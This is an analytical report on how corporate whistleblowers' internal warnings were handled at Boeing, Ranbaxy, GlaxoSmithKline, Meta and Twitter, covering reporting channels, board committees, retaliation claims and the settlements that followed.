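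That same spring, another Boeing employee noticed an irregularity in a required test where the 787's wings join the fuselage and told a manager, who took it to executives. Boeing found that several people had recorded the test as complete without performing it, and informed the FAA, which opened an investigation. On April 29, Scott Stocker, the head of the 787 programme, praised the unnamed employee in a memo to staff, according to the same Fortune article.

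| | Fuselage gaps | Missed tests |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | A way of assembling the aircraft could weaken it over time | Workers had not done a test that the records showed as done |
| How to check it | Measurements, fatigue analysis and engineering judgment | Questioning the workers and repeating the test |
| Who was at fault, if the claim was true | People responsible for the assembly method | Several employees who broke company rules |
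| Cost of agreeing | Possible inspections or repairs across the fleet | Repeat tests, discipline and a check on delivered aircraft |
| Managers' response | By Salehpour's account, to ignore him and warn him about delays | To tell executives |
| Timing | Over several years | Spring 2024, during intense scrutiny of Boeing |

Any of these differences could explain why one concern moved quickly and the other did not, and two cases are too few to show which mattered. Other cases at Boeing add a little evidence. Mohawk's claim was also relatively easy to check, since an investigator could compare the records with the parts. So was a claim by John Barnett, a former quality manager at the South Carolina factory where Boeing assembles 787s. He said his superiors had told him to falsify the records of lost defective parts and had refused to report the losses to the FAA. Barnett complained to the FAA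 in January 2017, and two months later it concluded that 53 such parts were missing, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

Both men say that raising their concerns inside the company achieved nothing, so even a claim that is easy to check may not be properly investigated. But they accused managers, while the missed tests reflected badly on a few people who had broken the rules. Executives could agree with the employee who reported the tests without admitting that they had made a bad decision themselves.

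Accepting the report meant that workers had to repeat the tests on unfinished aircraft, but by then hiding the problem could have done Boeing far more harm. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that bolts were missing after repairs at the Renton factory, and Boeing was again under pressure from regulators and Congress. Stocker's memo also came less than two weeks after Salehpour's testimony, when Boeing badly needed an example of its system working. That may explain why Boeing publicised the case, though the missed tests were real.

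The employee told a manager, which is how most Boeing employees prefer to raise concerns, but the expert panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded concerns raised this way. If the manager had reacted as Salehpour says his did, Speak Up might have had no record of the missed tests. Boeing had also tried for years to replace inspections by separate quality staff with checks by production workers, and the FAA objected in 2017 and again in 2021. With fewer inspectors, safety depends more on workers reporting problems and managers passing those reports on.

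### What a 500% rise in reports can mean

In April 2024 Boeing announced that use of Speak Up in the first quarter had risen by 500% from a year earlier, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Number of Boeing Workers Reporting Safety Concerns Skyrockets in 2024* (2024). Boeing has since described the growth in reports as a sign of trust, which may be true.

Reports can increase because employees trust the channel more or because they notice more problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees notice 1,000 problems in one quarter and report 5% of them, or 50. A year later, they file 300 reports in a quarter. They may have noticed 1,000 problems again and reported 30% of them because they trust the channel more. Or they may still have reported only 5%, but of 6,000 problems, which would mean the factory is in serious trouble. Reports would also increase if employees used the portal for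 concerns they used to mention to a manager, or if ten people reported the same fault.

The timing suggests that the Alaska Airlines accident caused part of the jump. Boeing reported a 220% rise for 2024 as a whole, to 3.2 times the 2023 level. If the 2023 reports were spread evenly over the year, reporting fell from six times the 2023 level in the first quarter of 2024 to an average of about 2.3 times that level over the other three quarters. Boeing now says that reports "nearly quadrupled" between 2023 and 2025, which implies that they grew by no more than about 25% in 2025.

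The FAA also received more than 11 times as many whistleblower reports about Boeing in the first five months of 2024 as in all of 2023, according to Fortune (2024). This increase also has more than one explanation, since the FAA had been encouraging employees to come forward. But if trust in Speak Up had been the main reason internal reports rose, it is hard to see why external reports would have risen so sharply at the same time.

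To tell whether rising reports reflect more trust or more defects, Boeing needs a measure of defects that does not depend on employees' willingness to report them. It began unannounced product audits at five commercial aircraft sites in January 2025 and completed 475 that year. If such audits found fewer defects while reports kept rising, more trust would be the likelier explanation. Boeing says hours spent on rework fell by 25% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which already points to that explanation. This is more encouraging than a count of reports, though rework can also fall because people miss defects.

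It would also help to know how many Speak Up reports proved correct and how long Boeing took to close them. Boeing says it substantiated 42% of its ethics cases, but many ethics cases are unrelated to aircraft safety.

### Retaliation claims and outside checks up to 2026

Boeing says that it prohibits retaliation and that employees who speak up do not face it. Several employees dispute this. According to Quartz, Mohawk said in his June 2024 complaint that he had experienced retaliation for using Speak Up and now faced dismissal. He also said a senior manager had told him that he was frightening colleagues by threatening to go to the FAA. Barnett's retaliation case, which he filed in 2017, was still unresolved when he died in March 2024.

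The engineers' union brought a case over two members who had argued with supervisors for six months about safety practices. The union says both then received identical negative performance reviews in 2022. The two engineers had been afraid to use Speak Up because they expected Boeing to ignore them. Boeing called the allegations unsubstantiated. The union's director accused the company of hiding its report on the matter from the FAA.

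These are allegations, and a bad review after a dispute does not prove that the dispute caused it. Plunkett and Anderson cite a judge's March 2024 ruling that Boeing had punished a group of pilots for union activity, not for raising safety concerns. But at a Senate hearing in June 2024, Calhoun admitted that "something went wrong" in the case of a worker who received 40 calls from a manager in two days after flagging a safety issue (Webster, *Boeing CEO Dave Calhoun admits ‘something went wrong’*, 2024).

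The FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and said it was tracking each one, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In its 2025 safety report, Boeing described every action it had planned in response as complete or substantially underway.

In June 2025 the NTSB found that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate in the two years before the Alaska Airlines accident and had not proactively identified and reduced risks (*Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*). Speak Up had been running throughout those two years. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommended that the FAA convene another independent panel to review the safety culture of Boeing's airliner division.

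## Ranbaxy and GlaxoSmithKline: drug quality warnings to a board committee and a compliance office

A report of a bad drug is harder to check than a report of a missing aircraft bolt, because a tablet with too little active ingredient usually looks just like a good one. Regulators therefore depend on the manufacturer's records. Stability tests show how long a drug keeps its strength in storage. Bioequivalence tests show whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the brand-name medicine it copies. US law counts a drug as "adulterated" if the factory broke the rules of good manufacturing practice, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the tablets.

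The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, relies heavily on applicants' honesty when it approves generic drugs. *Dirty medicine*, an investigation for Fortune (Eban, 2013), quotes Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generic-drug office for ten years, as saying that approval "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant". In 2009 US regulators inspected 40% of domestic drug plants but only 11% of foreign ones, and foreign companies could get weeks of notice before an inspection.

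Patients rarely notice when a batch of medicine is bad. In 2003, an antibiotic made by the Indian company Ranbaxy failed to bring down the fever of Dinesh Thakur's young son, but a brand-name version worked within a day. Thakur managed research information at Ranbaxy. His son's recovery didn't prove that the company's drug was defective, and he thought little of it until the following year, when he had reason to doubt Ranbaxy's data.

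### Ranbaxy's review and the board committee

Rajinder Kumar became head of research and development at Ranbaxy Laboratories, India's largest drug maker, in June 2004. Two months later he returned from South Africa, where he had met regulators about Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. The World Health Organization (WHO) had inspected the contractor that ran the patient tests and found identical results for different patients. On the flight home, a colleague told Kumar that the problem went well beyond that contractor. On August 18, Kumar asked Thakur to review the data behind every Ranbaxy product in every market.

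Thakur assigned each of his project managers a region and had them compare Ranbaxy's own data with what it had told regulators. After ten days, Kumar had enough for a four-page report to the chief executive, Brian Tempest. Ranbaxy had, for example, fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000. Kumar added that some of the problems seemed to have been apparent for more than a year and that he could find no record of anyone trying to resolve them. Tempest assured him that the company would do the right thing.

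Internal escalation had worked well so far. A senior executive had taken the problem seriously, people who could interpret the data had examined it, and the chief executive knew the results.

Later that year Kumar took the findings to the science committee of Ranbaxy's board. Tempest attended, as did the board's chairman, Tejendra Khanna, and Malvinder Singh, the founder's grandson and a key shareholder, who ran the pharmaceuticals business. Kumar used 24 slides to explain how Ranbaxy had fabricated some of the data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing every affected drug, repeating the suspect tests and telling regulators about every case. He also said he would resign unless he got full authority to fix the problems.

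Nobody gave it to him. According to Eban, only one director, a scientist, seemed surprised by the findings, and the others seemed more surprised by Kumar's threat to resign. Kumar resigned within two days. He later confirmed Eban's account of the meeting and said in a statement that the desire to put things right "was not forthcoming" from Tempest, the chairman or the board.

*Capping a scandal* (2019), an extract from a later book by Eban that The Week published, adds that a director asked Tempest, "Can you not bury the data?", and nobody answered. It says that Tempest then asked colleagues to destroy every copy of the slides and break up the laptop used to make them, and that nobody took minutes. The 2013 account that Kumar confirmed does not include these details, and Tempest declined to discuss them with Eban. If he did give the order, it failed, because Thakur later passed a copy of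 the findings to the US authorities.

The date of the meeting is also uncertain. The extract puts it on October 14, 2004. Subramanian reported in *Ranbaxy's directors did not hear the whistle* that Thakur has described two presentations, one at a closed board meeting in Thailand in September and one to the science committee on December 21. Ranbaxy's records list a committee meeting on December 21, and Singh denied that the board had met in Thailand. October fits best with Eban's statement that Kumar, who had arrived in June, stayed less than four months.

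Two former directors spoke to Subramanian anonymously. One said the directors had not known of any fraud at the time. The other still did not believe there had been any, and saw the company's later guilty plea as a business decision by new owners. The first statement could be true of most of the board, because only two of Ranbaxy's eight independent directors, Khanna and a cardiologist, appear in its record of the December committee meeting. A concern raised with a board committee reaches some directors directly, but if the committee keeps no minutes, the others may never hear of it.

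Ranbaxy did act on the problems that outsiders had already found. On November 9 it took the seven AIDS drugs tested by the contractor off WHO's approved list and promised to retest them, but it did not disclose the other problems. In January 2005 its HIV project manager wrote, in an email copied to Tempest, that Ranbaxy had been "reasonably successful in keeping WHO from looking closely at the stability data". The manager wanted no further inspection of the factory at Dewas until Ranbaxy had fixed the problems there. Some managers may therefore have meant to fix the problems quietly, but patients were taking the drugs in the meantime.

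Ranbaxy's *Annual Report 2004* (2004) attributed Kumar's departure to unforeseen personal problems. A threat to resign gives managers a reason to listen only if they want to keep the person. Kumar's resignation removed the most senior executive pressing for a recall and left Thakur without a protector. About three months after the presentation, internal auditors arrived in Thakur's department for what they called a routine review and stayed for ten weeks. In April 2005, the company accused him of viewing pornography on his office computer. Thakur denied it and says he gave Ranbaxy evidence that its IT staff had planted the searches. He resigned on April 24. Ranbaxy declined Eban's requests for interviews, so the evidence of retaliation is mainly Thakur's account.

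### Thakur's approach to the FDA

On August 15, 2005, Thakur wrote under a false name to WHO and to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil. He posed as a Ranbaxy scientist whose employer was forcing him to falsify data. Nobody replied. He then wrote to the head of the FDA, and an official arranged a conference call. Ten days after the call, the FDA approved another Ranbaxy AIDS drug, this one for children. The official told Thakur that the decision had been made before he contacted the agency and that only proof of fraud could reverse it.

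Thakur didn't know that the FDA had found him credible and was arranging inspections. Its inspectors had passed Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in December 2004. When they returned in February 2006 with Thakur's information, they found that staff routinely discarded raw test data. The different results at the same factory suggest that inspectors can see little without an insider's help.

The FDA moved slowly even after it heard from Thakur. In 2008 it stopped imports of 30 Ranbaxy products, 11 of which it had approved after he first contacted it. The agency says it acted appropriately on the evidence it had at the time.

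The Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo bought control of Ranbaxy that year and later accused Singh of hiding Kumar's findings from it. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal agreed by two votes to one. The majority found beyond reasonable doubt that Singh knew of the findings and deliberately concealed them, according to Nath's judgment in *Daiichi Sankyo Company Limited vs Malvinder Mohan Singh And Ors* (2018). Singh and the other sellers argued that Daiichi had known about the US investigations and that Kumar's document was not material. The tribunal's ruling concerns what Singh knew in 2008, but it is still the best evidence that Ranbaxy's management understood the warning, because each side could challenge the other's evidence.

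### Cheryl Eckard and the Cidra factory

Cheryl Eckard began warning GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2002 about its factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, which the FDA was already watching. The plant made $5.5 billion worth of GSK's products. On July 1, 2002, the FDA sent it a warning letter, the agency's main notice of serious violations. The FDA also told GSK that two new drugs made there, the diabetes medicine Avandamet and the antibiotic Factive, would have to wait until it reinspected the plant. GSK sent Eckard, a manager in its global quality department, to lead a team of more than 100 people to correct the problems. The fullest account of what followed is the *Third Amended Complaint* (2008) by her lawyers, Getnick & Getnick, which gives her side. GSK settled the case, so most of the complaint was never tested at trial.

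On August 14, 2002, a quality manager at Cidra told a meeting about problems the FDA had missed. Staff had found nine cases inside the plant of different drugs or strengths mixed together. But when customers reported similar mix-ups, Cidra told the FDA they were very unlikely to have happened there. The plant also had 283 overdue investigations into manufacturing faults, and more than 20,000 pieces of equipment urgently needed calibration.

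Eckard called the vice president for quality in North America immediately after the meeting, and the next day she called Janice Whitaker, the head of global quality. Eckard recommended that GSK stop all shipments from Cidra, halt production for two weeks to investigate, and tell the FDA about the mix-ups. In September she also spoke to David Pulman, who ran manufacturing in North America. By her account, his overriding concern was getting the plant ready for the FDA's inspection. Eckard says Whitaker and Pulman had the authority to do everything she asked but did none of it. The FDA approved Avandamet that October.

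Stopping all shipments from Cidra might have left patients without widely used heart and diabetes medicines, which could have been a defensible reason for GSK to refuse. But GSK would have had to weigh that risk against the risk of patients taking the wrong tablets, and Eckard describes no such assessment. She believes the pending approvals decided the matter. On April 2, 2003, she sent seven managers a detailed memo on the plant's most serious risks, and none of them replied.

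Eckard asked for a full analysis of the mix-ups as a priority in August 2002, but GSK's Cidra plant did not produce one until May 2003. It traced most of them to one production area, where workers had not properly cleaned drums before using them for another drug. Eckard had been right about the mix-ups, but she alleges that Cidra still did not tell the FDA or recall anything. GSK also looked into reports that employees were diverting rejected tablets to the black market. It closed that inquiry for lack of evidence, though Eckard thought the inquiry was inadequate. Her claim that diverted tablets reached American patients remains unproven.

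Eckard lost her job the same month. GSK called it a redundancy, one of many after the merger that had created the company. The company had asked for volunteers in March, and she had expressed interest before changing her mind. In May the personnel department told her she had no choice. The timing, a month after her memo, makes retaliation plausible, but GSK can point to her brief interest in the redundancy package.

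### What the compliance office could do

Eckard contacted the compliance office only after her dismissal. In July 2003 she called GSK's chief executive, JP Garnier, and its general counsel in Britain, who declined to speak to her. GSK would not say whether Garnier knew of the call, according to City A.M.'s *GSK whistleblower tried to spill the beans to boss in 2003*. A secretary to the company's US general counsel referred her to the vice president for compliance, whom she called on July 14.

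On August 27 she went through the problems again in a call with other compliance staff. After the call, she believed that the department lacked authority inside GSK and that the company was unlikely to correct anything, whatever the outcome of "their investigation, if any". She called the FDA's San Juan office the same day and talked for two to three hours. On October 3, after another conversation with the compliance office, she told the FDA that GSK did not intend to act on her report. Her complaint does not list any findings by the compliance office or anyone who acted on them. The FDA began investigating the factory in October.

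Six weeks is a short time to investigate a large factory, and Eckard was judging the compliance office's authority from a telephone call. But she had already been warning GSK for a year. Pulman was by then in charge of manufacturing worldwide. If Eckard was right that Pulman and Whitaker had the final say over recalls and production, the compliance office could have stopped the factory only by persuading the executives who had already turned her down.

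Ranbaxy's committee already had enough power to act, so more would have made no difference. The chairman, the chief executive (Tempest) and the head of the pharmaceuticals business (Singh) were all in the room, but Tempest and Singh were responsible for the sales that a recall would have cut. GSK's compliance staff had no production target to meet, but apparently could only investigate and advise. The power to halt shipments might have made a difference there, provided the staff agreed with Eckard.

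### What the settlements admitted

In October 2010 GSK's subsidiary SB Pharmco agreed to plead guilty to releasing four adulterated drugs from Cidra; Eckard's complaint had named 20. The subsidiary's plea was an admission of a crime, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million* describes the civil claims against GSK itself only as what the government "contends".

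Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty on May 13, 2013, to seven felony counts. Four of them were for knowingly making false statements to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Takeaways from largest drug safety settlement* (2013). The company admitted that its test records were incomplete and that it kept distributing an acne drug for 13 months after the drug failed stability tests, according to Getnick & Getnick's *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*.

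| | GSK, 2010 | Ranbaxy, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Company that pleaded guilty | SB Pharmco Puerto Rico | Ranbaxy USA |
| Admitted | Releasing four adulterated drugs | Selling adulterated drugs from two Indian factories, not filing required reports, and lying to the FDA |
| Settled as allegations | False claims on government health programmes | False claims on government health programmes |
| Left undecided | Whether Cidra misled the FDA, and why Eckard lost her job | Fabricated data in most of the 40 countries, and how the board committee responded |
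| Criminal payment | $150 million | $150 million |
| Civil payment | $600 million | $350 million |

Both insiders were right about much of what they alleged, though the pleas did not confirm all of it. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that it was unknown whether Ranbaxy's drugs had harmed anyone. In *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013), Eban reported that Ranbaxy said it was disappointed by "the conduct of the past", and that its chief executive, Arun Sawhney, called it "a different company today", with a new board and management. No Ranbaxy executive faced criminal charges.

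Some industry lawyers thought the Cidra case made too much of ordinary violations. A writer on the FDA Law Blog argued that companies normally settle such matters in discussion with the FDA, with "no news story", until a dismissed employee sues. Cidra had been in discussions with the agency since at least 2001. But such discussions work only if the company tells the regulator what it knows, and Eckard's central complaint was that Cidra did not.

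### Whether the reward drew them outside

Both settlements grew out of qui tam lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and shares in whatever it recovers. The US law behind them is the False Claims Act, which dates from 1863 and which Congress strengthened in 1986, according to Getnick & Getnick (2014). It applies to medicines because public health programmes such as Medicare pay for them, and a bill for a substandard drug can count as a false claim.

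The person's complaint stays secret from the company for at least 60 days while the government investigates and decides whether to join the suit. When Eckard sued, a company that lost could owe three times the government's loss, plus up to $11,000 for each false claim. She received about $96 million, or 22% of the federal share of GSK's civil settlement. Thakur received $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal share of Ranbaxy's.

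Judging by the dates, the whistleblowers did not rush to the government for the reward. Employers fear that rewards like these tempt employees to take problems to the government that the company would have fixed if given the chance, according to The Employment Law Group, a firm that represents whistleblowers. The law offers no reward for a warning inside the company, and some other US laws protect only people who report externally.

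| | Eckard | Thakur |
|---|---|---|
| First internal warning | August 2002 | August 2004, through Kumar |
| Left the company | May 2003 | April 2005 |
| First contacted the FDA | August 27, 2003 | August 15, 2005 |
| Filed the lawsuit | 2004 | April 2007 |
| Settlement | October 2010 | May 2013 |

The evidence is strongest for Thakur. He waited 20 months after first writing to the FDA before he sued, although the law generally rewards only the first person to file. He says he learned in March 2007 of an organisation that finds lawyers for whistleblowers, and that until then he "had no idea what a whistleblower was."

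Eckard's motive is less clear, because she sued much sooner after calling the FDA. An employee planning to sue might also warn the company first, since proof that managers knew of a problem strengthens a false-claims case. But Eckard pressed GSK from the inside for nine months, and after her dismissal she appealed to its chief executive, lawyers and compliance office before she called the FDA. Someone who mainly wanted money had little reason to give GSK so many chances to fix the factory and reduce the claim.

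The reward may have mattered more to Eckard and Thakur once they were outside their companies. Eckard's case took more than six years of investigation and negotiation, according to Getnick & Getnick (2015). Thakur became more deeply involved in his case after he found a lawyer. Both had used internal channels, so their cases can't show how often rewards tempt people to skip them.

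## Meta and Twitter: warnings to chief executives and a board

Cheryl Eckard could name the manufacturing rules that GSK's factory was breaking, but employees who worry about a social media product often have no such rule to cite. A feature may make some share of teenagers feel worse, but this harm is statistical, so nobody can point to a single defective post as an inspector can point to a mislabelled tablet. The evidence is usually the company's own research, which outsiders cannot repeat without access to its users and data.

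A hotline is badly suited to such a concern. The people who handle its reports decide whether somebody broke a law or a company rule, so if an engineer reports that an app makes many 13-year-olds miserable, they may correctly find no violation and close the case. (Some AI companies have since given safety concerns a separate route from misconduct.) The executives who run a product decide whether it should change, so several insiders at Meta (called Facebook until October 2021) took their warnings up through management, in two cases as far as the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. At Twitter, the dispute was over what executives had told a committee of the board.

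### Arturo Béjar's survey

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015. According to his *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) to the US Senate, his team learned that well over 90% of the problems users reported did not violate company policy. In half of the incidents that teenagers found most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. He returned in 2019 as a part-time consultant to Instagram's well-being team, after his teenage daughter and her friends repeatedly faced harassment and unwanted sexual advances on social media. The tools his old team had built for bullied teenagers were gone, and nobody on the new team knew about the earlier work.

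Meta judged its safety record mainly by "prevalence", an estimate of how much of what users see breaks its rules. Prevalence can be low even when many users are upset, because most of what upsets them is allowed. When Béjar's daughter posted about cars, for example, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen." She could delete the comment or block its author, who could still post similar comments to someone else. Béjar wanted users to be able to tell Meta what had upset them, rather than have Meta take down more content. He also wanted the people responsible to hear that it was unwelcome, since 90% of people whose content was reported said they had meant no harm.

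In November 2020 he and his colleagues proposed that Instagram set formal goals for reducing bad experiences, as users defined them. Instagram did not adopt everything they asked for but gave them more resources, according to his notes in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023), from Senator Blumenthal's office. They used these resources to build a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF).

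Meta's researchers ran the survey in the summer of 2021. They asked each respondent which of five problems, chosen at random from a list of 22, they had experienced in the past seven days. Just over half, 51.6%, had experienced at least one. The figure was 54.1% among those aged 13 to 15 and 31.2% among those aged 45 and over. The slides reporting these results, which the Molly Rose Foundation (2024) submitted to the British regulator Ofcom, show that the list included bullying and self-harm, but also seeing too many advertisements and having the app freeze. The 51.6% is therefore a poor measure of harm, and the answers on particular problems are more informative.

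### The email to Zuckerberg

In September 2021, Béjar raised the results with Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer; Chris Cox, the chief product officer; and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. On the evening of October 5, he emailed Zuckerberg and copied in the other three. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testified to the Senate about the company's internal research the same day (Ortutay, 2023). Béjar had first checked the email with several colleagues, some of them senior, which he describes as the normal way to bring an issue to the executives.

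He told Zuckerberg that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week, that 1% of those had reported it, and that Instagram had removed the content in 2% of the reported cases. By those figures, one in 5,000 people with a bad experience got the content taken down. He also wrote that among users aged 13 to 15, 21.8% had been bullied in the past week, 39.4% had felt worse after comparing themselves with others, and 24.4% had received unwanted advances. He asked the company to fund work on what content was causing the bad experiences, how much of it broke the rules, and which product changes would help. He added, "I might be wrong about my assessment", and invited corrections.

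The figures for teenagers that company researchers had given Béjar were too high, because they covered only those who had reported at least one bad experience. The researchers later put the share of all teenagers who had received unwanted sexual advances at 13%, which is consistent with the earlier figure, since 24.4% of the 54.1% who had had a bad experience is about 13%. The same correction would reduce bullying to roughly 12% and negative comparison to about 21%. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, later objected that the survey had not defined unwanted advances precisely. His criticism is fair, because the question could cover anything from a clumsy compliment to a threat, but one in eight teenagers reporting such advances in a single week is a good reason to find out what they experienced.

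Sandberg replied with sympathy for Béjar's daughter but, he says, offered no concrete ideas. Mosseri asked for a meeting, and Béjar sent him the corrected figures beforehand. Zuckerberg never replied, which Béjar could not recall happening before in years of dealing with him.

Competent people had therefore studied the problem, and their findings had reached everyone with the power to act, but Meta did not give a decision with reasons. It could have answered that the survey was too vague, that the proposed tools would not work or that other harms mattered more, and Béjar could then have disputed the answer. Nobody was obliged to answer him, and he had nobody to appeal to, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

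By that autumn, The Wall Street Journal had used the company's internal studies to report that Instagram was harmful to some teenage girls. In an email to Sandberg and another executive, Zuckerberg then suggested doing less research of this kind and observed that Apple did not seem to study such things, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*. He had a point about incentives, since a company that studies its harms gives critics evidence that rivals avoid producing by not looking. But stopping the research would also leave Meta's executives less informed about those harms.

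### From the Senate to a settlement

Béjar did not go public when his work at Instagram ended in late 2021. When government investigators subpoenaed him in 2023 to testify about his emails, he concluded that nothing had changed in two years. A teenager on Instagram still had no way to mark a conversation as an unwanted sexual advance. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on November 7, 2023, and proposed that social media companies publish figures on teenagers' bad experiences every quarter, as they do with their finances. He did not allege retaliation in his testimony.

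Senators later asked Meta for every reply to the October 2021 email and every message forwarding it, in a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023). Béjar testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta in February 2026, according to *Former Meta executives hope New Mexico trial leads to better safeguards* (Hughes, 2026). In video testimony to the same jury, Mosseri said that with more than two billion people on Instagram, some problematic content would inevitably be seen, according to Newsday.

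In August 2026 Béjar was a central witness in a federal trial in Oakland, California, where a group of states accused Meta of designing its apps to hook children and lying about the risks. He said the company culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to deliver features that dealt with the problems. Under cross-examination he agreed that his colleagues at Meta had been well qualified and that none of the risks he worked on had been solved, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Meta's lawyers appeared to want the jury to conclude that the problems were hard, not that the company had neglected them, though both could be true. Difficulty does not explain why Instagram made protections such as "quiet mode", which mutes notifications, optional. Béjar compared this to an airbag that the driver has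 to switch on before every trip.

Meta has added many protections since 2021. In September 2024 it announced it would place users under 18 in Teen Accounts, which restrict messages from strangers and sensitive content. A spokeswoman told TIME that hundreds of millions of teenagers with these accounts were receiving less unwanted contact. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that child safety experts and some former employees consider such features "little more than window dressing".

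The trial ended in its second week, when Meta settled with 51 states and territories, so no jury decided whether Béjar was right about Meta's conduct. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Meta denied the allegations, and the judge approved the deal within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

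Two of the settlement's terms resemble what he lacked inside the company. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must give teenagers a better way to report harmful content and answer 90% of their reports within six hours. It must also give an independent auditor wide access to information and let the auditor take concerns to the attorneys general. Under the terms as described there, an employee who writes to the chief executive still has no right to a reply.

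### Sophie Zhang and the fake pages

Meta's chief executive did not answer Béjar's email. Sophie Zhang, a Facebook data scientist, did get replies to her warnings, but they amounted to telling her that the problem would have to wait behind other work. She joined in January 2018 to work on fake engagement, such as likes from accounts that do not represent real people. That year she found that someone managing the page of Juan Orlando Hernández, the president of Honduras, was using hundreds of fake Pages to make his posts look popular. Julia Carrie Wong reported this in the Guardian in April 2021, based on Zhang's account and internal documents.

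The operation exploited a gap in the rules. Facebook allowed each person only one account, but one account could run many Pages, which were meant for businesses and public figures. A user could give a Page an ordinary name and photograph and use it to like and comment on posts as if it were a person. Zhang's team dealt with spam, while another team handled political influence campaigns, so it was unclear who should act.

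Zhang raised the case of the Honduran network with one team after another and eventually with Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of fighting abuse. Rosen replied that Facebook faced hundreds or thousands of kinds of abuse and should start with the most important countries and problems. Facebook took that network down in July 2019, nearly a year after she first reported it. Zhang also found that Azerbaijan's ruling party was using thousands of Pages to harass the opposition. Facebook didn't remove the Azerbaijani network until October 2020, more than a year after her report.

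Rosen gave a reason, and no company can investigate everything at once, but the way Facebook ranked cases was flawed. A fake campaign in a small country affects few of Facebook's users and gets little attention from American newspapers, even if it matters enormously to people there. Nobody responsible for Honduras had a say in its priority.

Facebook dismissed Zhang in September 2020 for poor performance. She says managers had told her to spend less time on political manipulation and more on her assigned work, so she and Facebook may be describing the same conduct. She turned down a severance payment of about $64,000 that would have restricted what she could say. On her last day she posted a long memo for her colleagues, hoping to push the company to act, and somebody leaked it to BuzzFeed News. She went public herself seven months later. Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with her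 description of its priorities and that it had taken down more than 100 networks of coordinated fake accounts.

### Why Frances Haugen copied the documents

Haugen joined Facebook in June 2019 to work on political misinformation and later moved to a team that countered espionage. She escalated less formally than Béjar or Zhang. In October 2021, she told a committee of the British Parliament that she had repeatedly complained that important safety teams had too few people. She also said managers had encouraged employees to be proud of doing so much with so little. When she later saw things that worried her about national security, she did not know whom to tell.

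Haugen had lost trust in Facebook in December 2020, when it broke up its civic integrity team shortly after the US election. The company said it was spreading the team's work across a larger organisation, but she saw the move as a sign that her superiors would not take her concerns seriously. That month a Wall Street Journal reporter contacted her. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from Facebook's internal network, where thousands of employees could read them. She gave documents to the newspaper, and her lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US companies tell investors.

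Haugen did not take the research on teenagers to Zuckerberg or the board before copying it, so her case cannot show how they would have responded. It does suggest that an insider might not try because senior people at the company can already read the research, and a message from a product manager would tell them little that was new.

Facebook replied that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. These are reasonable grounds for caution about her account of the executives' motives, but they don't affect whether the documents were genuine. Most employees who do a company's research are in the same position. Facebook also said that on 11 of 12 issues, all except body image, teenage girls who were struggling had more often said that Instagram made things better than worse. On the day Haugen testified, Zuckerberg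 wrote that it was "just not true" that the company put profit before safety. Béjar, who had spent years in meetings with those executives, sent his email a few hours later.

### Peiter Zatko and the slides for Twitter's board

Peiter Zatko had the access that Haugen lacked. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, hired him as head of security in November 2020, after teenagers had hacked the accounts of Barack Obama and other famous users. Zatko, a well-known hacker often called Mudge, had run cybersecurity research for the US Defense Department. He concluded that thousands of employees had too much access to Twitter's central systems and that many of its servers ran outdated software.

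According to Zatko's later complaint, executives told him early in 2021 to give the board his findings orally and in general terms instead of in a detailed written report. A director who hears a short talk has no document to reread, compare with next year's figures or show to an outside expert. Zatko also alleges that executives had an outside consultant's report edited to hide the extent of the problems.

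The main dispute concerned a meeting of the board's risk committee in December 2021. Parag Agrawal had just succeeded Dorsey, after several years as the chief technology officer responsible for much of the engineering that Zatko criticised. Zatko says he objected to the slides prepared for the committee because they were misleading. The Washington Post, which published his complaint in August 2022, gave two examples:

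- A slide showed that 92% of employees' computers had security software installed. It left out that the software had found about a third of the machines to be insecure.
- A graph suggested that fewer people had excessive access to Twitter's systems. It counted only the few hundred with the most powerful access, while the number with broad access was in the thousands and had risen slightly.

If Zatko is right, the directors would have come away with the wrong impression even if every number was accurate, and they could not have corrected it by reading more carefully. Ranbaxy's science committee had seen the full findings and did not act on them, but by Zatko's account Twitter's committee never had the chance to decide whether to act.

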